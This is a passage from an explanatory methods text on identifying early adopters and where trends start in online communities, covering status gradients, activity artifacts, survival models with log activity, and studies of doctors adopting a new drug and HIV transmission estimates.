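Nobody can identify a discovery until the item has become popular, so recent choices are hard to score. Medo and colleagues measured popularity at the end of their data, which gives older items more time to gather collectors. Shi and colleagues measured each paper's citations a fixed number of years after publication. This gives old and new papers the same amount of time, but the longer the wait, the more out of date the list of discoverers is when it is ready.

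Popularity can also depend on who happened to choose first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared two predictors of an item's later popularity: early participants' choices and the item's intrinsic appeal, measured by its popularity when participants chose independently. Among people who saw only weak signs of what others had chosen, later popularity had a correlation of 0.32 with early choices and 0.74 with intrinsic appeal. When social influence was strong, the correlations were 0.72 with early choices and 0.56 with intrinsic appeal. Among AI agents, early choices were the better predictor at both levels of influence, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.998.

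In a population like that, an agent may appear to discover hits because its early choices help create them. Calling such an agent a good judge of quality would be a mistake, even if it reliably passes the surprisal threshold.

Medo and colleagues used a simulation to test whether their method works when popularity only partly reflects quality. Of 4,000 simulated users, 600 chose items by quality and the rest followed popularity. Nearly all of the users the method identified as discoverers were among the 600. But it identified at most about ten of them, so a user's absence from a list of discoverers is very weak evidence about their judgment.

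A measure based on hits also misses people who are early to adopt items that don't become hits. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) found customers who systematically bought new products that later flopped. Such customers can be extremely willing to try new things without ever discovering a hit. To measure general readiness to try new things, the analyst should count early adoptions of all new items, whether or not they succeeded.

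### When there is no formula

Many scores are more complicated than a count of successes. *A Novel Approach to Participant-Level Influence Calculation in Viral Cascades* (Hagar, Wahedi and Dunford, 2023) proposes one for posts that spread through a platform. For each cascade it joins, an account earns the logarithm of the number of later participants, multiplied by a weight that is 1 for the first participant and 0 for the last. The account's score is the sum over all its cascades.

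The score is a poor guide to readiness, though counting volume may be right for Hagar and colleagues' purpose, which is to find accounts that spread a lot of content. They say the weight falls to about zero after the halfway point, but with their recommended setting, the square root of the account's relative position, an account exactly halfway through a cascade still gets 71% of the full weight. In cascades of about 1,000 participants, joining ten at random positions would add about as much to an account's score as being first in six.

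An analyst could compare each account's score with the score it would get if participants had joined each cascade in random order. That would correct for how many cascades the account joined, but not for its tendency to join them sooner because it posts more. To correct for both, the analyst has to simulate each order one participant at a time, picking the next from the remaining accounts with probability proportional to their activity rates.

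*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) uses this kind of simulation to test whether two accounts share so many of the same items that they are probably working together. When accounts act at random, the median similarity between two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 when each has ten recorded actions to more than 0.9 when each has 500. A similarity that would be suspicious between two quiet accounts can therefore be normal between two busy ones. To save computation, the method simulates each combination of activity levels once, with 100,000 draws, and reuses the result for every pair of accounts with those levels.

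Other methods also keep each item's popularity fixed. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) repeatedly picks two purchases at random and swaps the buyers, so every user keeps the same number of items and every item keeps the same number of users. This matters for very active users, who may have already bought most of the popular items and have only obscure ones left. The method ignores dates, but an analyst studying earliness could restrict the swaps to purchases from the same week. Each item would then gain users at its real pace, which would also account for chances that vary over time.

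The number of simulations limits what an analyst can claim about any one agent. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) examined how concentrated users' comments were in a few communities on Reddit and Moltbook. It kept each user's total number of comments fixed and reassigned the comments at random ten times. Ten simulations are enough to show how much concentration to expect from users with few comments, but even a user whose comments are more concentrated than in all ten has a *P* of about 1 in 11. Shi and colleagues' cutoff for their 124 discoverers was about 0.00009, which would take more than 11,000 simulations to reach for each level of activity.

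## Comparing early and late adopters with the platform's usual mix of activity

Sometimes an analyst wants to know which part of a community a trend starts in, rather than which individuals are unusually early. Sociologists have given two answers. Some of the first diffusion studies found that early adopters had higher social and economic status than other people, which suggests that trends begin with a community's leading members. Other sociologists followed Georg Simmel's 1908 essay on "the stranger", who brings in ideas from outside, and looked for the start of trends at the community's margins.

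Active members of a website write most of the posts containing almost any word, including "the", so a simple count of who posts about a trend nearly always favors them. Rotabi and Kleinberg therefore ask whether active members write a larger share of the posts about a trend than they do of posts in general. They call their measure the *status gradient* because they use the number of posts a person writes as a rough proxy for status.

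### From a bursting word to a number

The trends are words that suddenly become more common. Rotabi and Kleinberg assume that each word has a normal rate of use and a high rate that is a fixed multiple of it. They then find the sequence of normal and high weeks that best fits how often the word appeared, with a penalty for switching between the two so that one odd week doesn't count as a trend. An unbroken run of high weeks is a *burst*, and its first week becomes week 0 for that word.

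They keep only bursts of at least eight weeks, and only words that people used at least once every three months for a year before and after week 0. From the remaining words, they take the 500 with the strongest bursts in each dataset, line them up by week 0, and pool the posts that contain them.

For each week *t*, *g*(*t*) is the median activity level of the people who wrote those posts, counting each person once per post. *H*(*x*) is the share of all posts in the community, on any subject, written by people whose activity level is at most *x*. The status gradient is *f*(*t*) = *H*(*g*(*t*)).

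Because *g*(*t*) is a median, people at or below it wrote about half of the posts with trending words. If they also wrote half of all posts, *f*(*t*) is 0.5, and active members wrote their usual share of the posts with trending words. If they wrote 60% of all posts, *f*(*t*) is 0.6, and active members are overrepresented among the posts with trending words. If *f*(*t*) is below 0.5, less active members are overrepresented.

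A value of *f* means that people above the median level use trending words *f*/(1 − *f*) times as often per post as people at or below it. This ratio is 1.5 for a value of 0.6 and 2.3 for 0.7.

### A community of ten

Suppose ten members have written 100 posts in total, with individual counts of 30, 20, 10, 10, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2. Members with at most 8 posts wrote 30% of the total, those with at most 10 wrote 50%, and those with at most 20 wrote 70%. A new word appears in five posts a week for three weeks.

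| Week | Activity levels of the five authors | Average | Median, *g*(*t*) | Status gradient, *f*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the burst | 8, 10, 20, 30, 30 | 19.6 | 20 | 0.70 |
| First week of the burst | 6, 8, 10, 20, 30 | 14.8 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks later | 4, 7, 8, 10, 30 | 11.8 | 8 | 0.30 |

The author of a post picked at random has written 16.8 posts on average, while the average member has written 10. The first figure is higher because the busiest member wrote 30 of the 100 posts. Measured against 16.8, the status gradient shows the word starting among active members and then moving to less active ones. By the third week, members with at most 8 posts account for three of the five uses, though they write only 30% of the community's posts. An analyst who used the average member as the baseline would instead conclude that the word was used mainly by active members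 throughout, because all three averages in the table are above 10.

Five posts are too few for a real study. If the word appeared in posts at random, the value would still be 0.30 or lower about 16% of the time. Rotabi and Kleinberg merge neighboring weeks until each point on the curve is based on at least 1,500 posts. With that many independent posts, chance would rarely move the value more than 0.03 from one half. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, since several posts may come from the same person.

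### Readers, reviewers and researchers

Rotabi and Kleinberg applied the method to Amazon reviews from three departments, five large Reddit communities, two beer-review sites, and the titles of papers on DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and arXiv (a repository of scientific preprints). The largest dataset, Reddit's gaming community, has 33.9 million posts and comments by 1.8 million people. The bursting words include "kindle" in Amazon's book reviews, "skyrim" in the gaming community and "cloud" in DBLP titles.

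On Amazon, Reddit and the beer sites, the status gradient was almost always above one half, meaning that active members used trending words more than their large share of posts would predict. In most of these communities, it dropped sharply at week 0 as less active people joined in. In the gaming community, the drop was much larger among people who started threads than among people who commented on them.

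Some of the words make the period before week 0 hard to interpret. The top words in Amazon's book reviews include "phoenix" and "bush", which reviewers had other reasons to use before they became trends. For example, a reviewer who mentioned a phoenix in an old fantasy novel was not an early adopter of the later trend.

Activity levels moved the opposite way among researchers. On DBLP, the activity level of authors using a trending title word rose to a peak around the start of the burst. The same happened in arXiv's statistics and computer science papers, and the other arXiv datasets peaked shortly after the burst began. Most papers have several authors, so Rotabi and Kleinberg gave each paper the activity level of its most active author. That could favor topics that attract large teams, but they got similar results with the median author.

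They suggest that the difference is between people who consume things and people who produce them. To test this, they computed the status gradient for the brands that Amazon customers reviewed. Brand activity rose at week 0, dramatically for music and for movies and TV, while reviewer activity fell. Beer brand activity rose mildly. For Reddit's world news community, where the websites people linked to stood in for producers, the curve was noisy and roughly flat.

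The evidence from brands is weaker than it looks, because a brand's activity level is the number of reviews its products receive. A hit film can cause a burst in the words of its title while also adding thousands of reviews to its brand's total. The rise at week 0 may therefore occur only because bursts tend to be about popular products. The evidence from papers doesn't have this problem, because an author's activity level is the number of papers they wrote.

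Even on arXiv, though, the answer depends on the behavior. In *Competition and Selection Among Conventions*, Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg (2017) studied the names that authors give to macros, typing shortcuts in the source files of their papers. Readers of the finished paper never see these names. New names tended to start with authors who had written fewer papers.

When two coauthors had previously used different names for the same macro, the less experienced author's choice won more often in their joint paper. When coauthors differed over title style, which everyone sees, the more experienced author tended to win. Rotabi and colleagues suggest that junior authors do more of the detailed work on the source files. Researchers studying the same people could therefore conclude that trends begin with more experienced authors if they looked at titles, or with less experienced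 authors if they looked at macros.

### Why running totals rise on their own

The status gradient results so far use final activity levels. Current levels, which count only the posts written to date, would produce a rise in almost any trend.

Suppose 100 people each post once a week for 40 weeks, and some of them use a new word between weeks 10 and 30. Each person's activity level, the number of posts they have written so far, is 10 at week 10 and 30 at week 30. If the analyst compares these levels with those for all posts in the record, a quarter of the posts have a level of 10 or less, and three-quarters have a level of 30 or less. The status gradient therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the word seems to move from the margins of the community to its core, even though everyone is equally active.

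Rotabi and Kleinberg remove this rise by ranking each post only against posts from the same week. A post's *fractional rank* is the share of that week's posts whose authors had a lower current level. In the example, all the authors tie in both week 10 and week 30, so the rise disappears. If another member posted twice a week, they would have 20 posts in week 10 and 60 in week 30, and would rank highest in both weeks. Rotabi and Kleinberg then compute the status gradient as before, using fractional ranks instead of activity levels.

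A person's rank can change even if their habits don't. If thousands of newcomers arrive in one week, more of that week's posts will come from people who rank below a long-standing member than before. This shift is appropriate when comparing a trend with the usual mix, but it doesn't mean the member has become more active or gained status.

Rotabi and colleagues handled the same problem in their study of macros by using matched pairs. Authors' experience, measured by the number of papers they had written so far, rose over time for every group of names, including names whose share of use was falling. The researchers paired each macro whose leading name changed with one whose leading name did not. The two macros had about the same total use, and their competing names had about the same early shares.

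Both sets of newer names started among less experienced authors, but only the names that later took over shifted substantially toward experienced ones. The general growth in experience affects both macros in a pair, so it cannot easily explain that difference. The early differences were small, however. Using the experience of first-time users in the early period, Rotabi and colleagues could correctly predict 60% of the time which macro in a pair would change its leading name, compared with 50% for guessing.

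### Uses and first uses

The status gradient counts every post that contains a trending word, including repeat posts by the same person. This reintroduces the activity artifact, because heavy users adopt sooner and then have more time to repeat the behavior.

Suppose that each agent in the example population of 100 heavy and 900 light agents uses a new word in every post after adopting it. The table shows the share of each kind of post that comes from heavy agents.

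| Time since launch | All posts | Posts with the word | First uses of the word | Posts by agents yet to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 53% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 days | 53% | 87% | 31% | 31% |
| 100 days | 53% | 64% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

After ten days, heavy agents write 87% of the posts with the word but only 53% of all posts, even though they are no more inclined to adopt it. Their share of posts with the word then falls toward 53% as light agents catch up. An analyst could easily read this as a trend that starts with a community's core and spreads outward.

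This could partly explain why Rotabi and Kleinberg's curves lie above one half, but it doesn't explain the sharp drop at week 0, because the artifact fades gradually. The size of the effect also depends on how much people repeat a word after first using it. If adopting the word made no difference to how often an agent used it, heavy agents would write 53% of the posts containing the word at every date.

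Words differ greatly in how often the same person repeats them. In *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups*, Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2010) compared the number of people who used a word with the number expected if a discussion group's words were shuffled at random among its posts. The expected number accounts for how much each person writes. In six months of posts to a Linux group, "thanks" and "redhat", the name of a software company, each appeared about 4,100 times. "Thanks" had 19% more users than expected, and "redhat" had 25% fewer.

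Altmann and colleagues also found that names of new products and public figures depended more than new slang on a few people repeating them. Early in the rise of "gnome", the name of a desktop program, less than half the expected number of people used the word. Many of the bursting words on Amazon and Reddit are also names of products or celebrities, so repetition may matter a lot there.

Counting only first uses removes the repetition, but the baseline must then be posts by agents who have yet to adopt, not all posts. In the table, heavy agents write 31% of first uses on day 10 and also 31% of posts by agents who have yet to adopt. These shares match because all the agents are equally ready to adopt. Comparing the 31% with heavy agents' 53% share of all posts would make them look reluctant, because most of them have already adopted and left the risk set.

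In the macro study, Rotabi and colleagues measure the average experience of everyone using a name separately from that of people using it for the first time. This shows whether the name is reaching new groups or just staying with its existing users as they gain experience, but not how many opportunities the first-time users had passed up.

### Totals that include the future

Final activity levels include posts written after adoption, so a trend can help turn users into core members, and their core status then seems to explain why they adopted it. For example, someone who joins the gaming community because of "skyrim" and stays for five years counts as a core member from their first post.

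The same problem affects measures based on friendships. In *Finding Early Adopters of Innovation in Social Networks*, Sziklai and Lengyel (2022) tried to identify early adopters of two social networks, iWiW in Hungary and Pokec in Slovakia. They ranked members on eight measures of network position, then checked how early the top 1,000 on each measure had registered. But the friendships they used include links to people who registered much later. Someone who joined iWiW in 2003 had seven more years to collect friends than someone who joined in 2010, so the best-connected members would tend to be early registrants anyway.

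How much later activity distorts a lifetime total depends on which users are compared. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, grouped Reddit users by the year they joined. Within each group, users who stayed longer had posted more from the start. A high lifetime total is therefore a reasonable sign that someone was active early on, at least relative to others who joined the same year.

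Comparisons between years are less reliable because people who joined Reddit later posted less than earlier members had, and they had fewer years to build up a total before the data ended. Pooling everyone can also badly mislead. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average comment got shorter over time, even though continuing members' comments in every group got longer after an initial drop. The average fell because newer members wrote shorter comments and made up a growing part of the site.

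The usual mix is also harder to define when a platform's membership changes. *Successive cohorts of Twitter users show increasing activity and shrinking content horizons* (2021) found that highly active people made up a growing share of Twitter's users. If an analyst compares a recent trend with posts from the site's whole history, active users will seem overrepresented in the trend because they have become more common across the whole site.

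Rotabi and Kleinberg got very similar results whether they used final levels or within-week ranks of current levels. Those ranks compare each post only with others from the same week and use no information about the future, so neither problem is likely to explain the main findings.

Comparing dates directly requires the same care. *The Community Archive* (2026) examined 100 words that X users adopted after 2018 and found that posts containing them were earlier, on the whole, in the core of its network than in the periphery. If the core posted more in the early years, any set of words would produce this result. Repeating the comparison with 100 old words would show how much of the gap is related to the words being new.

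### Status or opportunity

Even a perfect baseline cannot show whether active members adopt early because of their status, their interest in the subject or how much they read.

Replacing activity with a measure of network position may not help much. *The Road to Success* (Del Tredici and Fernández, 2018) identified the first person to use each of about 8,000 slang terms in 20 Reddit communities. These innovators were more central than other members, but centrality had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.91 with the number of posts a person wrote. If every post had the same chance of introducing a term, people who posted more would be more likely to be innovators, so the innovators would be both busier and more central than the average member. A fairer comparison would be with people who wrote posts picked at random from the same month.

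Del Tredici and Fernández also measured how much a person's contacts overlap with those of their closest contact. This overlap is high for members of tight-knit groups, and innovators were less likely than other members to belong to such groups. This finding is harder to attribute to activity, because active people tend to have slightly more overlap than quiet ones. Activity alone would probably have made innovators appear more likely to belong to tight-knit groups.

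The same reasoning applies to a study of French Twitter. In *How position in the network determines the fate of lexical innovations*, Tarrade, Chevrot and Magué (2024) followed nearly 400 new words through 650 million tweets and found that the earliest adopters were on the periphery of the network. Lasting words later spread to central users, but passing fads did not. Active Twitter users tend to be more central, so the activity artifact should make early adopters look central. Finding them on the periphery is therefore better evidence of a real difference than finding them at the core would have been.

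Central people can also adopt a behavior early even if they are slow to take it up after encountering it. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) measured how long Reddit users took to use a slang term after first encountering it, and found that people who connected otherwise separate parts of a community took longer than others. They may still be among the first to use a term if they encounter it long before everyone else.

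To separate status from opportunity, an analyst needs a measure of status that doesn't grow with every post. On Reddit, this could be whether a person was already a moderator when the new word appeared. If moderators used new words sooner than ordinary members who posted equally often in the same communities, the number of posts could not explain the difference. Moderators might still read more, but an analyst can't tell that from a record of posts.

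## Modeling the time to adoption with activity included

Comparing moderators with ordinary members who post equally often requires many people with matching activity, which a real community may not have. A survival model avoids matching by estimating how the hazard of adopting varies with activity, status and any other recorded variables. It also uses data on people who had not adopted when the record ended.

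Leaving those people out can badly distort a comparison. In the example population, the 100 heavy agents take 10 days to adopt on average and the 900 light agents take 100. If the record ends after 30 days, it will contain adoption times for about 95 heavy agents, averaging 8.4 days, and 233 light agents, averaging 14.2 days. The tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold because the light agents who would have taken longest are missing.

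### One row for each agent and period

The model starts from a table with one row for each agent in each period when that agent could still adopt. These are the rows for three of the café's customers, from the launch of oat milk on 1 March to the end of the records on 30 June.

| Customer | Month | Suitable drinks | First oat milk this month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | March | 20 | No |
| Carla | April | 22 | Yes, in the ninth drink |
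| Dev | March | 4 | No |
| Dev | April | 5 | No |
| Dev | May | 0 | No |
| Dev | June | 3 | No |
| Ewa | May | 12 | No |
| Ewa | June | 10 | Yes, in the fourth drink |

Carla has no rows after April because she left the risk set. Ewa first visited the café in May, so she has no rows before then. Dev has not switched and has rows until the records stop.

A row with hazard *h* contributes *h* if the customer adopts in that month and 1 − *h* otherwise. Multiplying the contributions of all the rows gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole record under the model. For example, Carla's two rows contribute the probability of not switching in March multiplied by the probability of switching in April, given that Carla had not switched before.

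Writing *y* = 1 for an adoption and *y* = 0 otherwise, the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum over all rows of

*y* ln *h* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *h*).

This is the formula for an ordinary regression with a yes-or-no outcome, so standard software can fit the model by finding the values that maximize the likelihood.

Suppose that every suitable drink has the same probability *q* of being a customer's first with oat milk. The three customers bought 44 drinks in months when they did not switch, so the likelihood is

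(1 − *q*)⁴⁴ × [1 − (1 − *q*)²²] × [1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰].

The likelihood is highest when *q* is about 3.4%. If the analyst left Dev out, the estimate would rise to 4.3%, because the data would be missing 12 drinks that Dev ordered without oat milk.

The café also knows which drink was a customer's first with oat milk, so the analyst could count drinks directly instead of grouping them by month. The customers switched twice in 57 opportunities, or 3.5%. Monthly totals give nearly the same answer here, but they include the 13 drinks that Carla bought in April after switching. Shorter periods would include fewer such drinks.

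### Why the model uses the logarithm of activity

An agent with *n* opportunities in a period avoids adopting only if all *n* pass without the behavior, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The hazard for the period is therefore

*h* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − *h*) = *n* × [−ln(1 − *q*)]. Taking logarithms again gives

ln(−ln(1 − *h*)) = ln *n* + ln(−ln(1 − *q*)).

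Statisticians call the left-hand side the *complementary log-log* of the hazard. Activity appears only in the first term on the right, and readiness only in the second. The next table shows what this does when *q* is 1%.

| Opportunities in the period | Hazard | Complementary log-log of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | −4.600 |
| 10 | 9.6% | −2.298 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.005 |

Each tenfold increase in activity adds about 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, to the complementary log-log of the hazard. The hazard itself does not rise in proportion to activity, because it cannot exceed 100%.

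An analyst can therefore fit the regression

ln(−ln(1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b* ln *n* + *cx*,

where *x* is another characteristic, such as being a moderator, and *a* can vary from period to period. If opportunity is the only reason that activity matters, *b* should be 1. The coefficient *c* then shows how readiness per action varies with *x*.

Logistic regression, which is more common, gives nearly the same answer when hazards are small. In the table, its slope would be 1.02 from 1 to 10 opportunities and 1.21 from 10 to 100. The steeper slope comes from the formula, but an analyst using this method with long periods could mistake it for extra readiness among busy agents.

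Biologists use the complementary log-log version to estimate how rare stem cells are. They test samples containing different numbers of cells and record how many samples give a positive result. Each cell is like one action, and the question is whether one suitable cell is enough to produce a positive result. R Documentation's *Extreme Limiting Dilution Analysis*, a software guide for these experiments, includes an example with 24 samples at each of five doses.

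| Cells in each sample | Positive samples | Expected if about 1 cell in 400 is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 400 | 15 | 15.1 |
| 800 | 21 | 20.7 |

The single-cell model fits these figures closely. To make the same comparison for adoption, an analyst could group agents by their number of opportunities and count how many in each group adopted.

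Epidemiologists have used similar methods to study couples in which one partner has HIV. In these studies, an action is a sexual act and *q* is the chance that it transmits the virus. *Statistical Analysis of HIV Infectivity Based on Partner Studies* (Jewell and Shiboski, 1989) develops ways to check the assumption that *q* is constant and to allow for errors in the number of contacts.

Those errors can matter a great deal when the count, *n*, is zero. The formula then gives a hazard of zero, so Dev's row for May carries no information and the analyst can drop it. The model rules out an adoption in such a row. In *Determinants of Per-Coital-Act HIV-1 Infectivity Among African HIV-1-Serodiscordant Couples*, Hughes, Baeten and colleagues (2012) followed 3,297 couples and found 86 transmissions between partners. In three of them, the infected partner had reported no sex since the previous test,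 and the researchers had to leave these cases out of their estimates. On a platform, an adoption with no recorded opportunities would suggest that the analyst had missed some posts or drawn the list of suitable actions too narrowly.

### What the coefficient means

Doubling an agent's activity multiplies −ln(1 − *h*) by 2 to the power *b*. When the hazard *h* is small, it is close to −ln(1 − *h*), so it about doubles with *b* = 1, rises by about 41% with *b* = 0.5, and rises by about 183% with *b* = 1.5. With *b* = 0, the hazard does not change.

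An estimate above 1 means the hazard rises faster than the number of opportunities. Busy agents may be more likely to adopt each time they act, perhaps because they are more interested or see more of what others are doing. People may also need several tries to learn a behavior. R Documentation suggests that a slope above 1 in the stem-cell experiments indicates that two or more cells must work together.

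An estimate below 1 has more possible causes. One is delayed display, in which agents decide first and show the decision at their next action. Suppose that every agent has a 1% chance a day of deciding to adopt, whether it acts once a day or ten times. After the first few days, the hazards of heavy and light agents are almost identical, so *b* is close to zero. (If everyone decides at the same moment, though, the hazard of showing the decision is proportional to activity, and *b* is 1 again.)

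Bursts can also lower the estimate, since a raw count overstates a bursty agent's opportunities. Competition for attention can lower it too, if busy agents see more new things.

Errors in measuring activity usually have the same effect. If true log activity varies across agents with a standard deviation of 1, and the measured version adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true coefficient of 1 will be estimated at about 0.8. A short record can easily produce errors of that size, because an agent expected to act four times in the month before a launch will often act only twice, or six times.

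*ELDA*, a web version of the stem-cell software from WEHI, an Australian medical research institute, includes an example with an estimated slope of only 0.293. At that slope, using ten times as many cells would only roughly double the rate of success. The test firmly rejects a slope of 1, but according to the accompanying explanation, this could be because the single-cell hypothesis is false or because samples differed between batches. A low slope in adoption data likewise shows that something is wrong with the simplest model, but not what.

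Even a slope estimate of exactly 1 doesn't prove that heavy users adopt earlier only because they have more opportunities. They could also be more enthusiastic, which would raise the slope, and act in bursts, which could lower it by the same amount.

### Fixing the coefficient, estimating it or changing the clock

An analyst who is confident that each action is a separate chance to adopt can fix *b* at 1, which statisticians call using log activity as an *offset*. The model then compares readiness per action, and it needs less data because it estimates one fewer number. But under delayed display, the offset would mislead in the same way as counting actions.

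Estimating *b* avoids imposing that answer and tests it. But the estimate will also absorb the effects of anything correlated with activity that isn't in the model, such as interest in the subject. If enthusiasts post more often and are also more likely to adopt with each post, *b* will include part of that higher likelihood, and a survey measure of enthusiasm will seem to matter less than it does. It is therefore worth fitting both versions to see whether the conclusions about the other characteristics change.

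A third approach measures time in actions. Each agent has its own clock, which moves forward by one whenever the agent has an opportunity to adopt and stops when the agent is inactive.

In *Activity clocks*, Gauvin, Panisson and colleagues (2013) tested a related idea with sensors that people wore at two conferences, in a hospital ward and in a primary school. The sensors recorded who was face to face with whom about every 20 seconds. The researchers then simulated an infection that spread at every contact with an infected person, and recorded when it reached each participant.

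The results depended heavily on when the infection started if time was measured by the clock, because people at a conference meet mostly during coffee breaks. Gauvin and colleagues instead counted how many contacts each person had from the start of the infection until they caught it. These counts followed a stable pattern regardless of when the infection started, and the pattern was similar at the conferences and the hospital. *Temporal networks of face-to-face human interactions* (2013) also describes matching results from conferences with very different schedules.

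The school was an exception. Gauvin and colleagues built artificial contact records that kept only the real distributions of gaps between contacts and of the number of contacts per pair of people. Results from these records differed from the real results by 0.04 to 0.14 at the conferences and the hospital, but by 1.6 at the school, on a measure where zero is a perfect match. This is probably because the school timetable let children from different classes meet only at certain times, and then all at once. A separate clock for each person cannot remove the effects of activity that rises and falls together across a whole group.

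Individual clocks, which measure time in an agent's own posts, also discard the calendar date. Suppose that nobody has heard of a new word until day 30, and that each post from then on has a 1% chance of being its author's first use. An agent that posts ten times a day will have written about 300 posts by day 30 and will adopt the word after about 400 on average. An agent that posts once a day will adopt it after about 130. The busy agent therefore looks three times as reluctant, even though both are equally likely to adopt the word in any given post once they know it.

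The solution is to use one row per action and include the date in each row. The model can then let *q* change over time for everyone. Fitting the model to this table is nearly the same as fitting it to a daily table with *b* fixed at 1, except that it also uses the order of actions within each day.

### Which doctors adopted a new drug first

The antiviral drug study by Iyengar and colleagues shows how such a model works with real data. Of the doctors they surveyed, 193 replied. The researchers dropped eight because data on their past prescriptions were missing. Of the remaining 185 doctors, 65 prescribed the new drug within 17 months of its launch.

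The table of doctors and months had 2,575 rows and 65 adoptions, so the average hazard was about 2.5% a month. The hazard had no upward trend, even though the number of adopters kept growing.

The survey measured doctors' standing among colleagues by asking each doctor to name up to eight doctors with whom they discussed treating the disease and up to eight to whom they referred patients. A doctor's *indegree* is the number of times other doctors named them. Doctors also rated their own influence on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings correlated only weakly with indegree (0.32).

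The model was a logistic regression that controlled for each doctor's earlier prescriptions of the two older drugs. It also included sales visits from the manufacturer, features of each doctor's practice, and a separate term for each month. The monthly terms account for anything that affected all the doctors at once, such as a new clinical trial.

Doctors with higher indegree adopted earlier. Each additional nomination was associated with about 16% higher odds of adopting in a given month, after adjusting for past prescriptions and sales visits. Doctors who had prescribed more of one older drug also adopted earlier, with roughly 1% higher odds for each prescription. Prescriptions of the other older drug had no clear relationship with adoption once the model included the first.

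Iyengar and colleagues then tested whether doctors were more likely to adopt when the colleagues they had named were already using the drug. They measured this social exposure in three ways:

- the number of those colleagues who had ever prescribed the drug;
- the number who had prescribed it in the previous month;
- the total number of prescriptions those colleagues had written for it in the previous month.

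Only the third measure had a statistically significant effect. Each prescription by a named colleague raised a doctor's odds of adopting in the next month by about 1%. The estimates for the other two measures were too imprecise to rule out an effect. For example, the estimate for each colleague who had adopted was compatible with anything from 19% lower odds to 16% higher odds.

The effect of colleagues' prescriptions was also weaker among doctors who considered themselves influential. When Iyengar and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was significant only for doctors who scored 4.25 or lower for self-rated influence, the bottom 43%. According to the study's *Online Technical Appendix*, the effect was also significant for the average doctor when the model left out the monthly terms, but that estimate might include the effects of events that affected everyone.

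Iyengar and colleagues suggest that doctors who often prescribe a drug are more persuasive because they have more experience with it. They compared this explanation with several others, including enthusiasm for the drug, expert status and having more patients in general. The next-best model measured enthusiasm by the new drug's share of a colleague's prescriptions. The data were about 3.7 times as likely under the model based on the number of prescriptions, which supports that model but is not conclusive.

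None of these comparisons measures how often two doctors talked about the drug. A colleague who prescribes it twenty times a month has more occasions to mention it than one who prescribes it once. Part of the influence of heavy prescribers could therefore come from their activity, even if each mention is no more persuasive than a light prescriber's.

Iyengar and colleagues also used the model to compare two marketing plans. One would persuade the most frequently named doctor in each city to adopt in the first month and then, in effect, to prescribe ten more units a month. The other would give all 185 doctors one extra sales visit. The first plan produced more total adopters after eight or twelve months, depending on the version of the model. This forecast is reliable only if colleagues' prescriptions caused the later adoptions.

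The study does not test whether the coefficient on log activity is 1, because the model uses the number of past prescriptions instead of its logarithm. This choice may affect the results. In the model, each past prescription raises the odds of adoption by about 1%, so going from 50 prescriptions to 100 raises them by about 65%, while going from 200 to 400 raises them about sevenfold. If past prescriptions measured only opportunity, each doubling would roughly double the odds at these low hazards.

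A model with the wrong curve for activity may attribute some of activity's effect to other characteristics of busy doctors. Indegree is an obvious candidate, since its correlation with past prescriptions was about 0.6 for both older drugs. Well-regarded doctors may really have been more ready to adopt, but refitting the model with log activity would show how much of the 16% remains.

### Differences that nobody recorded

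Even a model with the right curve leaves out some lasting differences between agents, such as curiosity or caution. These differences, called *unobserved heterogeneity*, can make the hazard appear to change over time when it doesn't.

Suppose that 100 agents each have a 10% chance of adopting on any given day and 900 agents each have a 1% chance. On the first day, the average hazard is 1.9%. By day 20, only about 14 of the first group have not adopted, compared with about 744 of the second. The average hazard among those who remain has fallen to about 1.2%, though no individual's hazard has changed.

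An analyst who didn't know about the two groups could conclude that the behavior was losing its appeal. The decline can also hide influence. If a burst of publicity on day 20 raised everyone's hazard by half, the average would still be about 1.7%, lower than on the first day.

If the two groups differ only in recorded activity, including log activity in the model solves the problem. Differences in readiness are harder to handle because they also affect the coefficient on activity. Suppose that half of all heavy agents and half of all light agents have a 1.9% chance of adopting per action, and the rest have a 0.1% chance. Heavy agents act ten times a day and light agents once.

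On the first day, the slope between the two groups is 0.98, close to the correct value of 1. By day 20, it has fallen to 0.25. Nearly all the readier heavy agents have adopted by then, while most of the readier light agents have not, so the analyst is comparing reluctant heavy agents with a more mixed group of light ones. A slope well below 1 can therefore occur even when every action is a separate chance to adopt and the analyst has counted the actions perfectly.

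Medical researchers face a similar problem when they recruit couples in which only one partner has HIV. *Higher prevalence of viral control in HIV-1-infected women in serodiscordant relationships* notes that couples in which one partner remains uninfected after some time are more likely to have characteristics that reduce transmission, such as frequent condom use or a weaker strain of the virus. The couples at highest risk may have left the risk set before the study began. The same would happen in a study of a new word if it started recruiting non-adopters a month after the word appeared.

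A common remedy is to multiply each agent's hazard by a hidden factor, called a *random effect* or *frailty*. The analyst cannot measure any one agent's factor but can estimate how widely the factor varies across agents, after assuming a shape for its distribution. Adding a random effect significantly improved the fit of Hughes and colleagues' HIV model. They suggest that couples differed in ways the study had not measured, though some of the variation could have come from inaccurate reports of how often couples had sex or used condoms. Of the 86 transmissions, 56 occurred in periods when the infected partner had reported using a condom every time.

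Iyengar and colleagues also tried random effects, and their software estimated the variation between doctors as essentially zero. In another version of the model, the estimate depended entirely on what they had assumed beforehand, and they took this to mean that the data had no information about the variation. They conclude that unobserved heterogeneity is not a concern. That seems too strong, because each doctor could adopt only once and just 65 did, so the model could easily have missed moderate differences between doctors.

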